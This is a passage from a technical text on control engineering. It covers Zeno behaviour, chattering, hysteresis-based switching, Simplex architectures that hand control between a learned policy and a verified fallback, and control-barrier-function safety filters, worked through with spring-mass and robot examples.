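Each switch takes some computing time, so a simulation that reproduces every switch effectively halts just before the two-minute mark, as Zheng, Lee and Ames explain in *Beyond Zeno* (2006). They regard such a model as incomplete and add a further mode for what happens afterwards. In their version for the tanks, the hose switches infinitely fast and delivers half its water to each. With the numbers above, tank 1 then stays at 1 litre and tank 2 empties in one more minute. If the controller instead always filled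 the emptier tank, both would fall by half a litre per minute and be empty after two more minutes. Johansson showed in *On the regularization of Zeno hybrid automata* (1999) that different ways of extending a model like this can lead to different behaviour afterwards. The original model does not determine which extension is right, so the engineer has to choose the one that matches the real equipment.

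The tanks illustrate a general cause of Zeno behavior. Heymann, Lin and colleagues write in *Analysis of Zeno Behaviors in Hybrid Systems* that such behavior can occur when a controller tries and fails to keep the state within limits by switching faster and faster. A decision module could fail in the same way if each of its controllers protected one limit at the expense of another.

Zeno behavior can also result from optimization. Suppose a motor can push the mass in the spring example with a force of at most 1 in either direction, and the goal is to minimize the total squared distance from the target over time. The best controller switches between full force one way and full force the other infinitely often in a finite time. Control theorists call this Fuller's phenomenon.

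Johansson proves that a Zeno trajectory approaches a single state if the state does not jump at switches and its speed grows at most in proportion to its distance from the origin. Usually, this limit must lie on every boundary where the system switches between the modes involved. For the tanks, it is the state with both volumes at their minimum. If the boundaries have no point in common, this kind of Zeno behavior cannot occur.

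### Sliding along a safety boundary

Suppose a delivery robot must stay within 100 cm of the middle of a sidewalk. The learned policy drives forward at 100 cm per second and drifts outward at 10 cm per second. The fallback drives forward at 60 cm per second and moves inward at 30 cm per second. The decision module uses the policy inside the limit and the fallback at or beyond it. At the limit, each controller moves the robot into the region where the other takes over, so the robot stays at the limit and keeps switching between them.

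The mathematician Aleksei Filippov defined the motion in such cases as a mixture of the two modes, with shares chosen so that the motion across the boundary cancels. If the policy moves outward at speed p and the fallback inward at speed q, the policy's share is q/(p + q), which here is 30/40, or ¾. The robot slides along the boundary at ¾ × 100 + ¼ × 60 = 90 cm per second, a motion that neither controller produces alone.

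A computer that samples the position every 0.02 seconds can only approximate this. The policy moves the robot outward by 0.2 cm per step and the fallback moves it inward by 0.6 cm, so the module uses the policy for three steps and then the fallback for one, switching 25 times a second. If the two controllers moved the robot across the boundary at equal speeds, the module would switch at every step, or 50 times a second. These rapid command changes wear out motors and gears and can set off vibrations that the engineer's model doesn't include.

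Sliding can also make a system unstable, because the average of two stable modes may be unstable. This happens with the earlier modes [[-1, 10], [0, -1]] and [[-1, 0], [10, -1]], with state variables a and b, if the first mode is active when a < b and the second when a > b. Near the line a = b with both variables positive, the first mode raises a and lowers b, while the second does the opposite, so both push the state onto the line. There the state follows the average of the two modes and diverges. A faster computer does not help, because the state then follows the unstable average more closely.

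In *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata* (1999), Egerstedt, Johansson and colleagues studied sliding in a mobile robot with 16 ultrasonic sensors. One controller steered towards a goal, and another steered away from any obstacle closer than a set distance. In simulation, switching directly between them made the robot chatter along the edge of the avoidance zone instead of sliding smoothly as in the ideal model, because it could not change its heading instantly.

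A third mode was then added that applies Filippov's mixture on purpose, weighting the two commands so that the robot drives along the boundary. The path was about as good as when the robot blended both commands throughout, and the same program also worked on the real robot. The mixture must be accurate enough for the robot to follow the boundary, but the system still has distinct modes, which makes it easier to analyze.

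### Hysteresis and the switching logic built on it

Hysteresis uses different thresholds for switching on and switching off. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. In the room model of Johansson and colleagues, the temperature x follows dx/dt = -x without heating and dx/dt = 25 - x with it. A single threshold of 19 degrees would make the heating chatter, but with thresholds of 18 and 20 it stays on for ln(7/5) ≈ 0.34 time units and off for ln(20/18) ≈ 0.11. Halving the gap between the thresholds almost exactly halves the cycle length.

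If the two hysteresis thresholds are a distance D apart and the state moves at a speed of at most S, at least D/S seconds pass between a switch at one threshold and the next switch at the other. This rules out both Zeno behavior and unlimited chattering as long as S is finite. The gap must also be wider than the sensor noise, or false readings will trigger switches.

Hysteresis can also govern the choice among many controllers. In supervisory control, engineers have several possible models of a poorly known process and a controller for each. A supervisor computes a monitoring signal for each model, which measures the model's recent prediction errors. Always using the controller whose model has the smallest signal could cause chattering when two signals are nearly equal. The logic that Morse, Mayne and Goodwin studied in 1992 keeps the current controller until its model's signal exceeds the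 smallest one by a fixed amount h. If h is 0.5 and the current signal is 3, the supervisor does not switch when the smallest signal is 2.6, but it does when the smallest is 2.4.

Whether a margin of 0.5 is large depends on the size of the signals. *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, 2003) therefore uses a ratio instead of a difference. The supervisor switches when the current signal is at least 1 + h times the smallest. This logic is called scale-independent because multiplying all the signals by the same positive factor changes no decision, even if the factor varies over time.

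That freedom makes it possible to count the switches. In the monitoring signals, the weight on old errors decays at a rate 2λ. Multiplying all the signals by e^(2λt) cancels this decay, so the scaled signals never fall. Suppose a controller takes over when its scaled signal is 1. Every other scaled signal is then at least 1, so the controller's own must reach at least 1 + h before the supervisor switches away from it. It is still at least 1 + h when the controller next takes over, because it cannot fall. Each return to the same controller therefore requires its scaled signal to grow by at least another factor of 1 + h.

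A controller can take over only when its signal is the smallest, so at that moment its signal is no larger than that of the correct model. With bounded noise, the correct model's scaled signal grows in the long run no faster than e^(2λt). For m controllers, this limits the switches to an average dwell time of

τ = ln(1 + h)/(2λm),

apart from an initial burst allowance. Two controllers with h = 0.5 and λ = 0.01 per second have an average dwell time of 10.1 seconds. With ten controllers it falls to 2.0 seconds.

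Hespanha and Morse used this bound in 1999 to prove that every signal stays bounded under any bounded noise and disturbance if λ/ln(1 + h) is small enough. Earlier proofs had relied on the switching eventually stopping, which noise usually prevents. Their theorem assumes that the process is linear and exactly matches one of finitely many models, and that each controller stabilizes its own model. The forgetting must be slower than the decay of the closed loops. Each monitoring signal must also include a positive constant so that the signals, and the margin between them, cannot shrink towards zero.

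The 2003 paper by Hespanha and colleagues relaxes the requirement of an exact match. It divides a continuous range of possible parameters into finitely many parts, each with its own controller, and allows small errors in the models. The proof still depends on a model close to the true process and on scaled signals that never decrease. A decision module that compares a machine's position with two thresholds has no such model or signals.

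### Position thresholds on the spring

If the spring example with friction 0.1 switches to the stiff controller when |x| rises above 2 and back to the soft controller when |x| falls below 1, the gap between the thresholds prevents chattering. But the mass may never settle.

On the way out, the soft controller is active until the mass reaches 2. On the way back, the stiff controller stays active until the mass reaches 1. Between 2 and 1 the mass therefore feels the soft pull x on the way out and the stiff pull 4x on the way in. The difference adds

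∫ 3x dx = 1.5 × (2² - 1²) = 4.5

units of energy in each half cycle. Beyond 2, the stiff controller is active in both directions, and its pull gives back on the return what it took on the way out. Friction removes more energy from a wide swing than from a narrow one, so the swing approaches the width at which friction removes exactly 4.5 units per half cycle.

The exact solutions of the two loops give the successive turning points. If the mass starts at rest at x = 2.1 under the stiff controller, they are:

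| Half cycles completed | Distance of the turning point from the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 3.56 |
| 20 | 3.78 |
| limit | 3.84 |

The steady oscillation has a period of 3.19 seconds, with four switches per period. A mass that starts farther out swings less and less widely until it reaches the same oscillation. A mass released from rest at x = 1.9 under the soft controller never reaches the upper threshold, so it settles at the target. Testing only small displacements would therefore miss this oscillation.

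The hysteresis gap between the thresholds makes the mass oscillate forever. With a single threshold at |x| = 2, both controllers pull the mass inward at the boundary, so the switching does not chatter and hysteresis is unnecessary. The total energy is ½v² + ½x² inside the boundary and ½v² + 2x² - 6 outside it. The two expressions agree at |x| = 2, so the energy does not jump when the controller switches, and friction drains it until the mass settles.

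A narrower gap can restore convergence. If the stiff controller returns control at 1.9 instead of 1, the gain drops to 1.5 × (4 - 3.61) = 0.585 units per half cycle. Friction removes more than this from any swing that reaches 2, so the mass settles. The borderline return position is about 1.88. A return condition that depends on both position and speed can also prevent the gain.

### Comparing the cures

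The following table lists the drawbacks of each cure for chattering in the delivery robot example. The computer samples the robot's position every 0.02 seconds unless the row gives another period. The blended rule increases the fallback's weight linearly from zero at 90 cm from the middle of the sidewalk to one at 100 cm.

| Rule | Switches per second | Farthest beyond the limit | Farthest back inside the limit |
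|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 25 | 0.2 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Hysteresis, return at 90 cm | 1.5 | 0.2 cm | 10 cm |
| Fallback runs for at least 1 s | 0.5 | 0.2 cm | 30 cm |
| Sampling every 0.4 s | 1.25 | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| Blending from 90 to 100 cm | 0 | none | 7.5 cm |

Under every rule, the policy has a three-quarter share in the long run and the robot advances at 90 cm per second. The rules differ in how often they switch and how much of the sidewalk the robot uses.

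Slower sampling limits how often the controller can switch, so it always excludes Zeno behavior. It also delays the reaction, so a robot that drifts outward at speed p can cross the limit by up to p times the sampling period. The designer has to move the threshold inward by at least that much.

A minimum dwell time prevents rapid switching even when the state moves very fast or the sensors are noisy. Applying it to the policy can delay an emergency takeover, while applying it only to the fallback makes the robot retreat farther than it needs to.

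Blending eliminates the switches. In the example, the robot settles 92.5 cm from the middle, where the fallback's weight is one quarter and the sideways motion cancels. But the blended command is a new controller, and a proof for the fallback alone does not cover it. If the policy steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, the average of their commands may steer the robot straight into it. Egerstedt and colleagues similarly preferred distinct modes because blending several active controllers makes it hard to represent each as a separate mode and verify the system systematically.

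For the spring, a Lyapunov function that decreases under both controllers also decreases under the blend, so part of the proof still applies. If the function increases under the policy, the blend must give the fallback enough weight to offset the increase. Blending therefore requires a calculation at every state where the commands mix, while switching to the fallback requires only the fallback's own proof.

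Hysteresis keeps the modes separate, but it requires a proof that the state takes some minimum time to cross the gap. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a group of machines that disconnect from their shared network to save bandwidth and reduce the risk of cyberattacks. While disconnected, each machine calculates an upper bound on the error in the group's estimates of the overall state, and it reconnects when the bound reaches 1. Once all the machines are connected, the bound falls, and they disconnect together when it reaches a lower threshold γ.

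In the proof, the bound's decay rate is at most α, so the recovery from 1 to γ takes at least ln(1/γ)/α seconds. The machines therefore cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time. With γ = 0.5 and α = 2 per second, the minimum recovery time is 0.35 seconds. Wei and colleagues prove separately that the error never exceeds 1 and that the machines stay within their safety limits. In a simulation of four connected power grids, the protocol kept phase and frequency within the required range, while the grids spent less time connected.

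A minimum time between switches is harder to establish when the state jumps, as the ball's velocity does at a bounce. For linear systems with such jumps, Clark shows that no positive minimum holds for all trajectories if the state triggers the jumps, because some states land back on the boundary immediately. But he proves that Zeno behavior like the ball's cannot occur in these systems, provided only the origin can remain on the boundary through endless jumps. Adding a constant term such as gravity to the equations can make Zeno behavior possible.

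## Staying within limits versus settling at the target

Under every rule in the last comparison, the delivery robot stays within a few centimetres of its limit but never returns to the middle of the sidewalk. Constraint satisfaction means the state never leaves an allowed set. Stability, in the sense engineers usually want, means the state converges to the target. A system can have either property without the other.

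With position thresholds of 2 and 1, the spring's steady oscillation reaches 3.84 from the target, so on a track from -4 to 4 the mass always stays within the limits but never settles. The stiff controller alone is stable and brings the mass from rest at x = 1 to the target, but the mass first overshoots to x = -0.92, so it would hit a wall at x = -0.5.

### The argument for a fallback

The safety argument for the Simplex architecture concerns only constraint satisfaction. It relies on a recovery region, an invariant set of states from which the fallback provably recovers without breaking a constraint. The argument has three premises:

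1. The region is invariant under the fallback, and every state in it satisfies the constraints.
2. The decision module switches to the fallback before the state leaves the region.
3. The model, the sensors and the timing are as accurate as the proofs assume.

The system therefore never breaks a constraint, whatever the policy does and however often control switches. If the state is in the region at the start of a control period, it stays there until the next one starts. Invariance keeps it inside while the fallback runs, and the module runs the policy only after checking that one period under it cannot take the state out.

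Suppose the mass on the spring must stay between -1 and 1, the stiff controller is the fallback, and the motor can push with a force of at most 5. The function V₂ = 4x² + 0.1xv + v² falls while the fallback runs, so the set V₂ ≤ 3.99 is invariant under the fallback, and |x| is below 1 everywhere in it. Inside this set, V₂ rises by at most 25 per second, whatever force the motor produces. If the computer samples the state every 0.01 seconds, V₂ can rise by at most 0.25 between samples. The module therefore lets the policy run only while V₂ is below 3.74.

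### What happens to the diverging rule

This argument does not use a Lyapunov function for the policy, a dwell time or a limit on the number of switches. The switching counterexamples depend on a mode that can raise the other mode's Lyapunov function without bound, but here the module stops the policy when V₂ reaches 3.74.

This check can be added to the rule that made the spring diverge. The mass leaves the target at speed 1 under the soft controller. V₂ is 3.44 at the first turning point and 3.17 when the mass returns to the target, so the check does not change the first half cycle. On the next swing, V₂ reaches 3.74 when the mass is 0.47 from the target, and the fallback takes over there instead of at the turning point. Without the check, the mass would have swung out to 1.65.

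The mass stays on the track, as the safety proof guarantees, but it never settles at the target, so the machine never finishes its task. The rule still returns control to the soft controller at x = 0, the soft controller raises V₂ again, and the fallback takes over again. Apart from small effects of sampling, the motion approaches a steady oscillation that turns back at 0.94 on either side, with a takeover every 1.6 seconds.

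### Testing the premises

Adding constraints to a stability proof can easily break invariance. The stiff controller's region of attraction is the whole state space. Removing the states with |x| above 1 leaves a strip that includes every speed, but a mass at x = 0.9 moving outward at speed 1.5 exits the strip even though the fallback is braking. Jäger and colleagues (2025) start by removing states in a similar way, but they also require the remaining set to be invariant.

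The proof must also use the force that the motor can supply. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) describes a recurring gap between assuming that a safe controller exists and constructing one under such limits. For example, a unit mass moving towards a wall at speed 2, with a maximum braking force of 1, needs a distance of 2 to stop. A region that includes this speed at a distance of 1 from the wall is therefore not a recovery region, whatever formula the fallback uses.

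To switch in time, the module must leave a margin for the worst that the policy can do before the next check. If the module checked the spring only every 0.1 seconds, it would have to allow for V₂ to rise by 2.5 and stop the policy at V₂ = 1.49, which a mass at rest reaches at a distance of 0.61. A module that receives the policy's next command in advance can predict the next state instead of allowing for the worst case, so it needs less margin.

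The premise about model, sensors and timing is the hardest to prove, because it concerns the machine itself. Three kinds of error eat into the spring's margins:

- An error of 0.05 in the measured speed changes V₂ by about 0.2, so the module has to stop the policy at about 3.53.
- An unmodelled push on the mass can raise V₂ while the fallback runs. The fallback keeps the state in the region only if the push is below about 0.1.
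- A digital fallback holds its force constant between samples. Over 0.01 seconds, the outdated force can differ from the correct one by 0.08, which uses up most of the allowance for pushes.

The fallback also fails if the computer is too slow. Holding the force for h seconds multiplies the square of the swing by 1 - 0.1h + 2h² per step. When h is above 0.05, this factor exceeds 1 and the swing grows, because the delayed pull adds more energy than the friction term removes.

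In robot tests in 2026, Jäger and colleagues found that their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest case, which is less than 10% of the control period. The slowest case is what matters here, and the true maximum could be higher than the measured one. They also point out that designs that compute a new safety proof in every period lose their guarantee if the calculation finishes late.

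### Is stability necessary for safety?

Jäger and colleagues (2025) call stability necessary but not sufficient for safety. To show that it is not sufficient, they describe a robot that follows its path stably but still hits an obstacle because it oscillates. However, stability is not necessary if safety means satisfying constraints, since the spring with the added check oscillates forever without leaving its track.

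Even the fallback need not be asymptotically stable. The frictionless controller u = -4x keeps 4x² + v² constant, so the set where this quantity is at most 4 is invariant and lies within the track. The fallback does need an invariant set, because if it respects the constraint forever from certain states, the set of all such states is invariant.

The claim is more reasonable when there are disturbances. A frictionless fallback cannot remove the energy that small pushes add, and pushes in time with the motion eventually drive the mass off the track. A robust fallback must therefore drive the state inward at the edge of the region, though it may do anything inside. Jäger and colleagues also construct their region from the fallback's region of attraction, so in their design the fallback's stability is part of the safety proof, but this does not imply that the combined system is stable.

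### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects the policy's command instead of handing control to another controller. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the allowed set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At every allowed state, some command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ -αh

for a chosen rate α > 0. Under such commands h never falls below e^(-αt) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 2 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. The filter lets the policy's command through if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise applies the closest command that does. For many machines this is a quadratic program, a small optimization problem that a computer can solve in every control period.

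To keep the spring's mass below x = 1 with α = 2, the inequality requires v ≤ 2(1 - x). The motor cannot change the speed instantly, so the filter applies the same kind of inequality to the gap 2(1 - x) - v, which gives

u ≤ 4(1 - x) - 4v.

At x = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the soft controller would apply a force of -0.59, and the filter changes it to -1.6.

The filter's guarantee holds only if some command within the motor's limits satisfies the inequality. Jäger and colleagues warn in 2026 that the guarantee is also lost if the solver fails or finishes late. Near the edge, small fluctuations can make the correction chatter.

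The result is still a switched system, with one mode in which the filter is inactive and another in which it corrects. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest case, a stable linear loop with two state variables and one linear constraint. Its results imply that the filtered spring converges to the target from every starting state, for any positive rates in the two inequalities. Obstacles, other constraints and additional state variables can each remove this guarantee.

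### How a filter can prevent settling

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) found that a robot can get stuck behind a round obstacle, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. The controller sets the robot's velocity in the plane. The target is the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The controller solves one quadratic program in which avoiding the obstacle is mandatory and approaching the target is optional. In simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4) failed to reach the target.

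A plain filter with the same obstacle produces the same trap. Suppose the unfiltered velocity is (-6x, -y), which leads to the target from every starting point. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), this velocity is (0, -4.5) and points straight into the disc, so the filter cancels it and the robot stops.

When a robot is on the edge slightly to the right, at x = ε, the policy moves it back to the left at speed 6ε. The filter turns the downward motion into sliding along the curved edge, which carries the robot to the right at 4.5ε/1.5 = 3ε. The leftward speed is greater, so the robot slides back to the top. Every robot on the edge above y = 3.6 ends up there.

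If the policy pulled the robot sideways only as strongly as it pulls it down, with velocity (-x, -y), the sliding would outweigh the sideways pull. Only a robot exactly above the obstacle would then get stuck.

Retuning cannot remove all such points. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that when a filter is added to a controller that reaches its target from everywhere, a single bounded obstacle in the plane always creates an odd number of unwanted equilibria, with one more saddle than stable points. The result assumes that each unwanted equilibrium is either stable or a saddle. A saddle attracts from some directions and repels in others. The example has a stable point at the top and saddles at (±1.37, 3.6). The three positions do not depend on α.

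In three dimensions, the same paper gives a filtered system that can circle forever. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, the state rotates around the first axis as it approaches the origin, moving slowly along that axis and six times as fast in the other two directions. With the filter, there is a closed orbit of radius 0.92 around the axis, on the side of the ball facing away from the origin. The orbit repels nearby states on the surface, so those inside it slide to the ball's farthest point from the origin and stop, while those outside it go around the obstacle.

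Kiss and colleagues also found an attracting cycle in a system with three state variables and a single linear constraint. Both modes are stable and the target is the only equilibrium, yet every solution they computed from outside a narrow region around the target converged to the cycle. The system was built for safety, but it has the same instability that Carmona and colleagues described in another system whose modes join without a jump.

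### Safe but not recovering

A safety filter monitors only the quantity it protects, so the rest of the state can diverge. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) includes a linear example in which the filter leads to an unbounded state.

Kiss and colleagues analyse a car with a filter that limits sideslip, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, to 2 degrees on one side. Steering away from the limit reduces sideslip at once, but it also makes the car rotate, and the rotation increases the sideslip again. Below 12.9 metres per second, the rotation dies out and the car returns to straight driving from every state. At 30 metres per second, the filter has to steer harder to hold the limit, which increases the rotation.

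Without the filter, the car is stable at both speeds. With it, a car at 30 metres per second and zero sideslip recovers only if its rotation rate is between -5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside this range, the model's rotation grows without bound even though the sideslip stays within its limit, so checking only the sideslip would miss the instability.

Alternation between two stable modes can do the same. Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*, revisit an example by Marchese and colleagues with two one-kilogram masses joined by a weak spring. The motor pushes the second mass, and the filter keeps the first from moving more than a centimetre past the target on one side. Both modes are stable for every α:

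| Filter rate α | Behaviour from the same starting state |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | settles after one intervention |
| 2 | settles slowly, with repeated interventions |
| 4 | diverges without breaking the constraint |

The system can diverge without violating the limit because the first mass can swing farther and farther on the unrestricted side. The boundary between settling and diverging lies near α = 3.25.

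### Guaranteeing progress as well

*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) proves that a linear system with one linear constraint converges exponentially to the target from any starting state if its filtered and unfiltered modes share a quadratic Lyapunov function. The eigenvalue test for two controllers that act through one motor applies here too. If a controller fails the test, convex optimization can be used to search for one that passes. A standard optimal controller for the roll of a mid-size aircraft, with the roll rate limited to 0.4 radians per second, passed without redesign.

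Guaranteeing convergence requires larger compromises for the two masses. With the original controller, a common quadratic function exists only for α below 0.914, although the simulations settled with α = 2. A designer can lower α, which makes the filter act earlier and keeps the mass farther from its limit. If the specification requires α = 4, the designer has to change the controller. Lawan and colleagues' replacement restores convergence, but it reacts about 5,000 times as strongly to the first mass's position. A real motor may not be able to supply the resulting forces, and the controller would severely amplify sensor noise.

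Around obstacles, staying within limits can conflict with settling at the target at a single state. At the top of the disc, only downward motion lowers the Lyapunov function 3x² + ½y² that Reis and colleagues use, but that motion would enter the obstacle. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) states the general requirement that, at every safe state, one command must satisfy both the barrier inequality and the Lyapunov inequality. Quadratic programs that make the Lyapunov inequality optional always have a solution, but they do not guarantee progress toward the target.

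Several designs restore convergence to the target, partly or fully. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) modifies the program to remove all unwanted equilibria inside the allowed set and one type on its edge, and it guarantees convergence from states near the target. Reis and colleagues rotate the Lyapunov function as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that the pull toward the target no longer points straight into the obstacle. For robots that can move directly in every direction, they prove that no equilibria remain on the edge. A hybrid controller, which adds discrete decisions to continuous feedback, can keep the robot to one side of the obstacle as it passes. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) proposes such a design with convergence from every safe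 starting state. This design requires a controller with memory and adds another switching rule to verify.

A cruder method is for a Simplex module to limit the number of takeovers. If the limit is 20 for the checked spring, the module reaches it after about half a minute. It then leaves the stiff controller in control, and the swing halves every 14 seconds. From then on, the machine loses the policy's performance and finishes the task only if the fallback can do so alone. A fallback that only stops the delivery robot keeps it safe on the sidewalk but doesn't deliver the parcel.

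## Recovery regions and the condition for handing control back

A Simplex design must set two boundaries, one where the fallback takes over from the learned policy and one where control can return to the policy. The fallback's Lyapunov function can supply both, because each of its sublevel sets is invariant while the fallback runs. A badly placed return boundary can make the machine switch between the two controllers forever, even when both are stable.

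### The largest ellipse inside the limits

The Simplex architecture, developed by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, depends on knowing from which states the trusted controller can recover, because nobody can predict what a faulty new controller will do. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe the architecture in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*. Their conference paper of the same year, *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, demonstrates it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a process that grows thin films on a surface. Nesti and colleagues later tested their version on a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm and on a small rover.

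For linear fallbacks, Danbing Seto and Lui Sha turned the search for such states into an optimization problem. Write the region as an ellipse x'Q⁻¹x ≤ 1, where Q is a positive definite matrix. The area of the ellipse is proportional to √det Q, and the largest value of a'x on it is √(a'Qa) for any vector a. If the fallback is u = Kx and A is the matrix of its closed loop, the problem is to maximize log det Q under three conditions:

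- AQ + QA' is negative definite.
- a'Qa ≤ 1 for every limit |a'x| ≤ 1 on the state.
- KQK' ≤ U², where U is the largest force the motor can supply.

The condition on AQ + QA' is the usual Lyapunov inequality for P = Q⁻¹, multiplied by Q on both sides, and it makes the ellipse invariant. The condition on a'Qa keeps the ellipse inside the state limits, and the condition on KQK' ensures the motor can deliver the force the fallback commands. All three are linear in the entries of Q, and log det Q is concave, so convex optimization software finds the largest ellipse.

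Suppose the mass in the spring example must stay within |x| ≤ 3 and the stiff controller is the fallback. Its energy, V = 2x² + ½v², changes at the rate -0.1v², so it never rises. A mass at rest at x = 3 has V = 18, so the recovery region is V ≤ 18, which allows speeds of up to 6. In the notation above, Q is diagonal with entries 9 and 36. The optimization can produce a slightly tilted ellipse with about 2.5% more area, but the energy is easier to work with by hand.

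The fallback needs a force of up to 12.0 inside this region. If damage halved the motor's force, the region would shrink to V ≤ 4.5. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure like this can change the machine's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works.

The energy region also has no margin for disturbances. V stops falling at the turning points, so even a slight outward push there can carry the mass past x = 3. A strict Lyapunov function leaves some margin at every point on the edge. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) includes bounded disturbances and input limits in the matrix inequalities and computes the feedback law together with the ellipse. Its filter mixes the normal and backup commands according to the state's distance from the ellipse's edge.

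An ellipse may leave out many states from which the fallback could recover. Yang, Islam and colleagues find the region with barrier certificates, functions that prove that no trajectory from the region reaches an unsafe state. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach within a given time. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) combines precomputed regions with reachability calculations made while the machine runs. For an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, the usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier approach. *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) also extends the region at run time, and one of its case studies is a car on a race track.

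### Handing control back to a stable policy

In the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan et al. (2019), the fallback takes over if the policy's action would lead within one time step to a state from which the fallback cannot guarantee safety. For the spring, those are the states with V above 18. The calculations below leave out the small margin that sampling requires.

Suppose the soft controller is the learned policy and the mass leaves the target at speed 4. After 0.78 seconds, V reaches 18, with the mass at x = 2.70 and still moving outward at speed 2.6. The stiff controller takes over and stops the mass just short of x = 3.

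The soft controller has its own energy, W = ½x² + ½v², which never rises while that controller runs. At every state,

W ≤ V ≤ 4W.

If the module returns control only when V ≤ 4.5, W is at most 4.5 at that moment and never rises above it afterwards. V therefore never exceeds 18, and the system never reaches the boundary again under the soft controller alone. In the example, the fallback must run for about 14 seconds before V falls to 4.5. In the worst case, the mass is crossing the target at speed 3 at the handover, and it still turns back at x = 2.78.

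For other pairs of controllers, suppose V ≤ μ₁W and W ≤ μ₂V at every state, and let c be the level of the recovery region. Handing control back when V ≤ c/μ, where μ = μ₁μ₂, has the same effect. The value of μ is 4 for the spring, and multiplying V or W by a constant does not change μ. If the fallback's function decays at rate λ, the state takes at most ln(μ)/λ seconds to get from the edge of the region to the return level. This is the dwell-time formula, but the fallback can hand back control sooner if it took over farther inside the region.

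A return level only slightly below c can be worse than having none. If the module in the example returns control at 90% of the region's level, V ≤ 16.2, it does so 1.1 seconds after the takeover, when the mass has just crossed the target at high speed. Nearly all the mass's energy is then kinetic, and the soft controller lets it swing so far out that V soon reaches 18 again. The motion settles into a cycle with a takeover every 1.6 seconds and turning points at x = ±2.95. As in the previous section's example, the mass stays on its track but never comes to rest.

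### A policy with no Lyapunov function

If the policy has no Lyapunov function, no return level can rule out another takeover, since the policy may steer straight for the boundary. The designer can still limit how often this happens. If V can rise by at most r per second inside the region, whatever the policy does, then getting from the return level c₀ to the region's level c takes at least

(c - c₀)/r seconds.

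For the spring, a sharper bound takes only a few lines. Under any force u of at most U, V changes at the rate v(4x + u). Let s = √(2V), the speed the mass would have if all its energy were kinetic. Since 4xv ≤ 4x² + v² = s² and |v| ≤ s, V rises at a rate of at most s² + Us. The rate of change of V is also s times that of s, so

ds/dt ≤ s + U.

With U = 12, V takes at least ln(18/15) ≈ 0.18 seconds to rise from 4.5 to 18 (equivalently, s from 3 to 6).

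The fallback then needs more than 13 seconds to bring V back down to 4.5, so successive takeovers are at least 13 seconds apart. This rules out chattering and Zeno behavior for every possible policy, but it does not make the machine useful, because a badly trained policy might be in control for little more than 1% of the time.

Lowering the return level hardly helps. Even if the fallback brought the mass to rest at the target before handing back control, the policy could drive it to the boundary in 0.46 seconds with a constant force of 12. To guarantee a longer time, the designer has to know something about the policy, such as a limit on the force it will use near the target.

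### Return conditions compared

The following table applies five return rules to the same takeover at x = 2.70, with the soft controller as the policy.

| Return condition | When the policy regains control | Later takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Timer of 13.9 s | after 13.9 s | none |
| V ≤ 4.5 | after about 14 s | none |
| V ≤ 16.2 | after 1.1 s | every 1.6 s, without end |
| The next state stays in the region | at once, with chattering for 0.23 s | none |
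| No return | never | none |

The timer and the level of 4.5 give almost the same result here because the takeover happened at the edge of the region. After a false alarm at V = 5, the level test would return control after about a second, long before the timer would. The timer needs no measurement at the moment of return, but it relies on the fallback performing as the model predicts. If a headwind has slowed the recovery, the timer will return control too early.

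The test on the next state applies the takeover rule in reverse, and it works surprisingly well. While the mass is still moving outward, the module switches rapidly between the controllers along the edge of the region. Once the mass has turned around, V also decreases under the soft controller, so the policy keeps control. It brings the mass back gently, and V is only 3.8 when the mass crosses the target. The next turning point is at 2.56.

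This success depends on the policy. With a different policy, the same test could leave the machine chattering at the edge indefinitely, as in the earlier example of the robot on the sidewalk. A module that can simulate the policy could look farther ahead and return control only if the predicted motion stays in the region for, say, the next two seconds. In the spring example, that test would accept the handover at the turning point and refuse the one at V = 16.2. The simulation takes computing time, and its prediction is only as good as the model. A barrier test is a compromise that needs less computation. It lets the policy act only if V approaches 18 slowly enough, for example at a rate of at most 2(18 - V).

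In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan et al. describe it, the fallback keeps control permanently after a takeover. This is the only one of the rules that guarantees convergence for every policy, but the machine loses its better controller for the rest of the mission after a single false alarm. Their own architecture therefore returns control to the neural network and adds a module that retrains the network after it proposes an unsafe action.

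### A delivery robot with a timer

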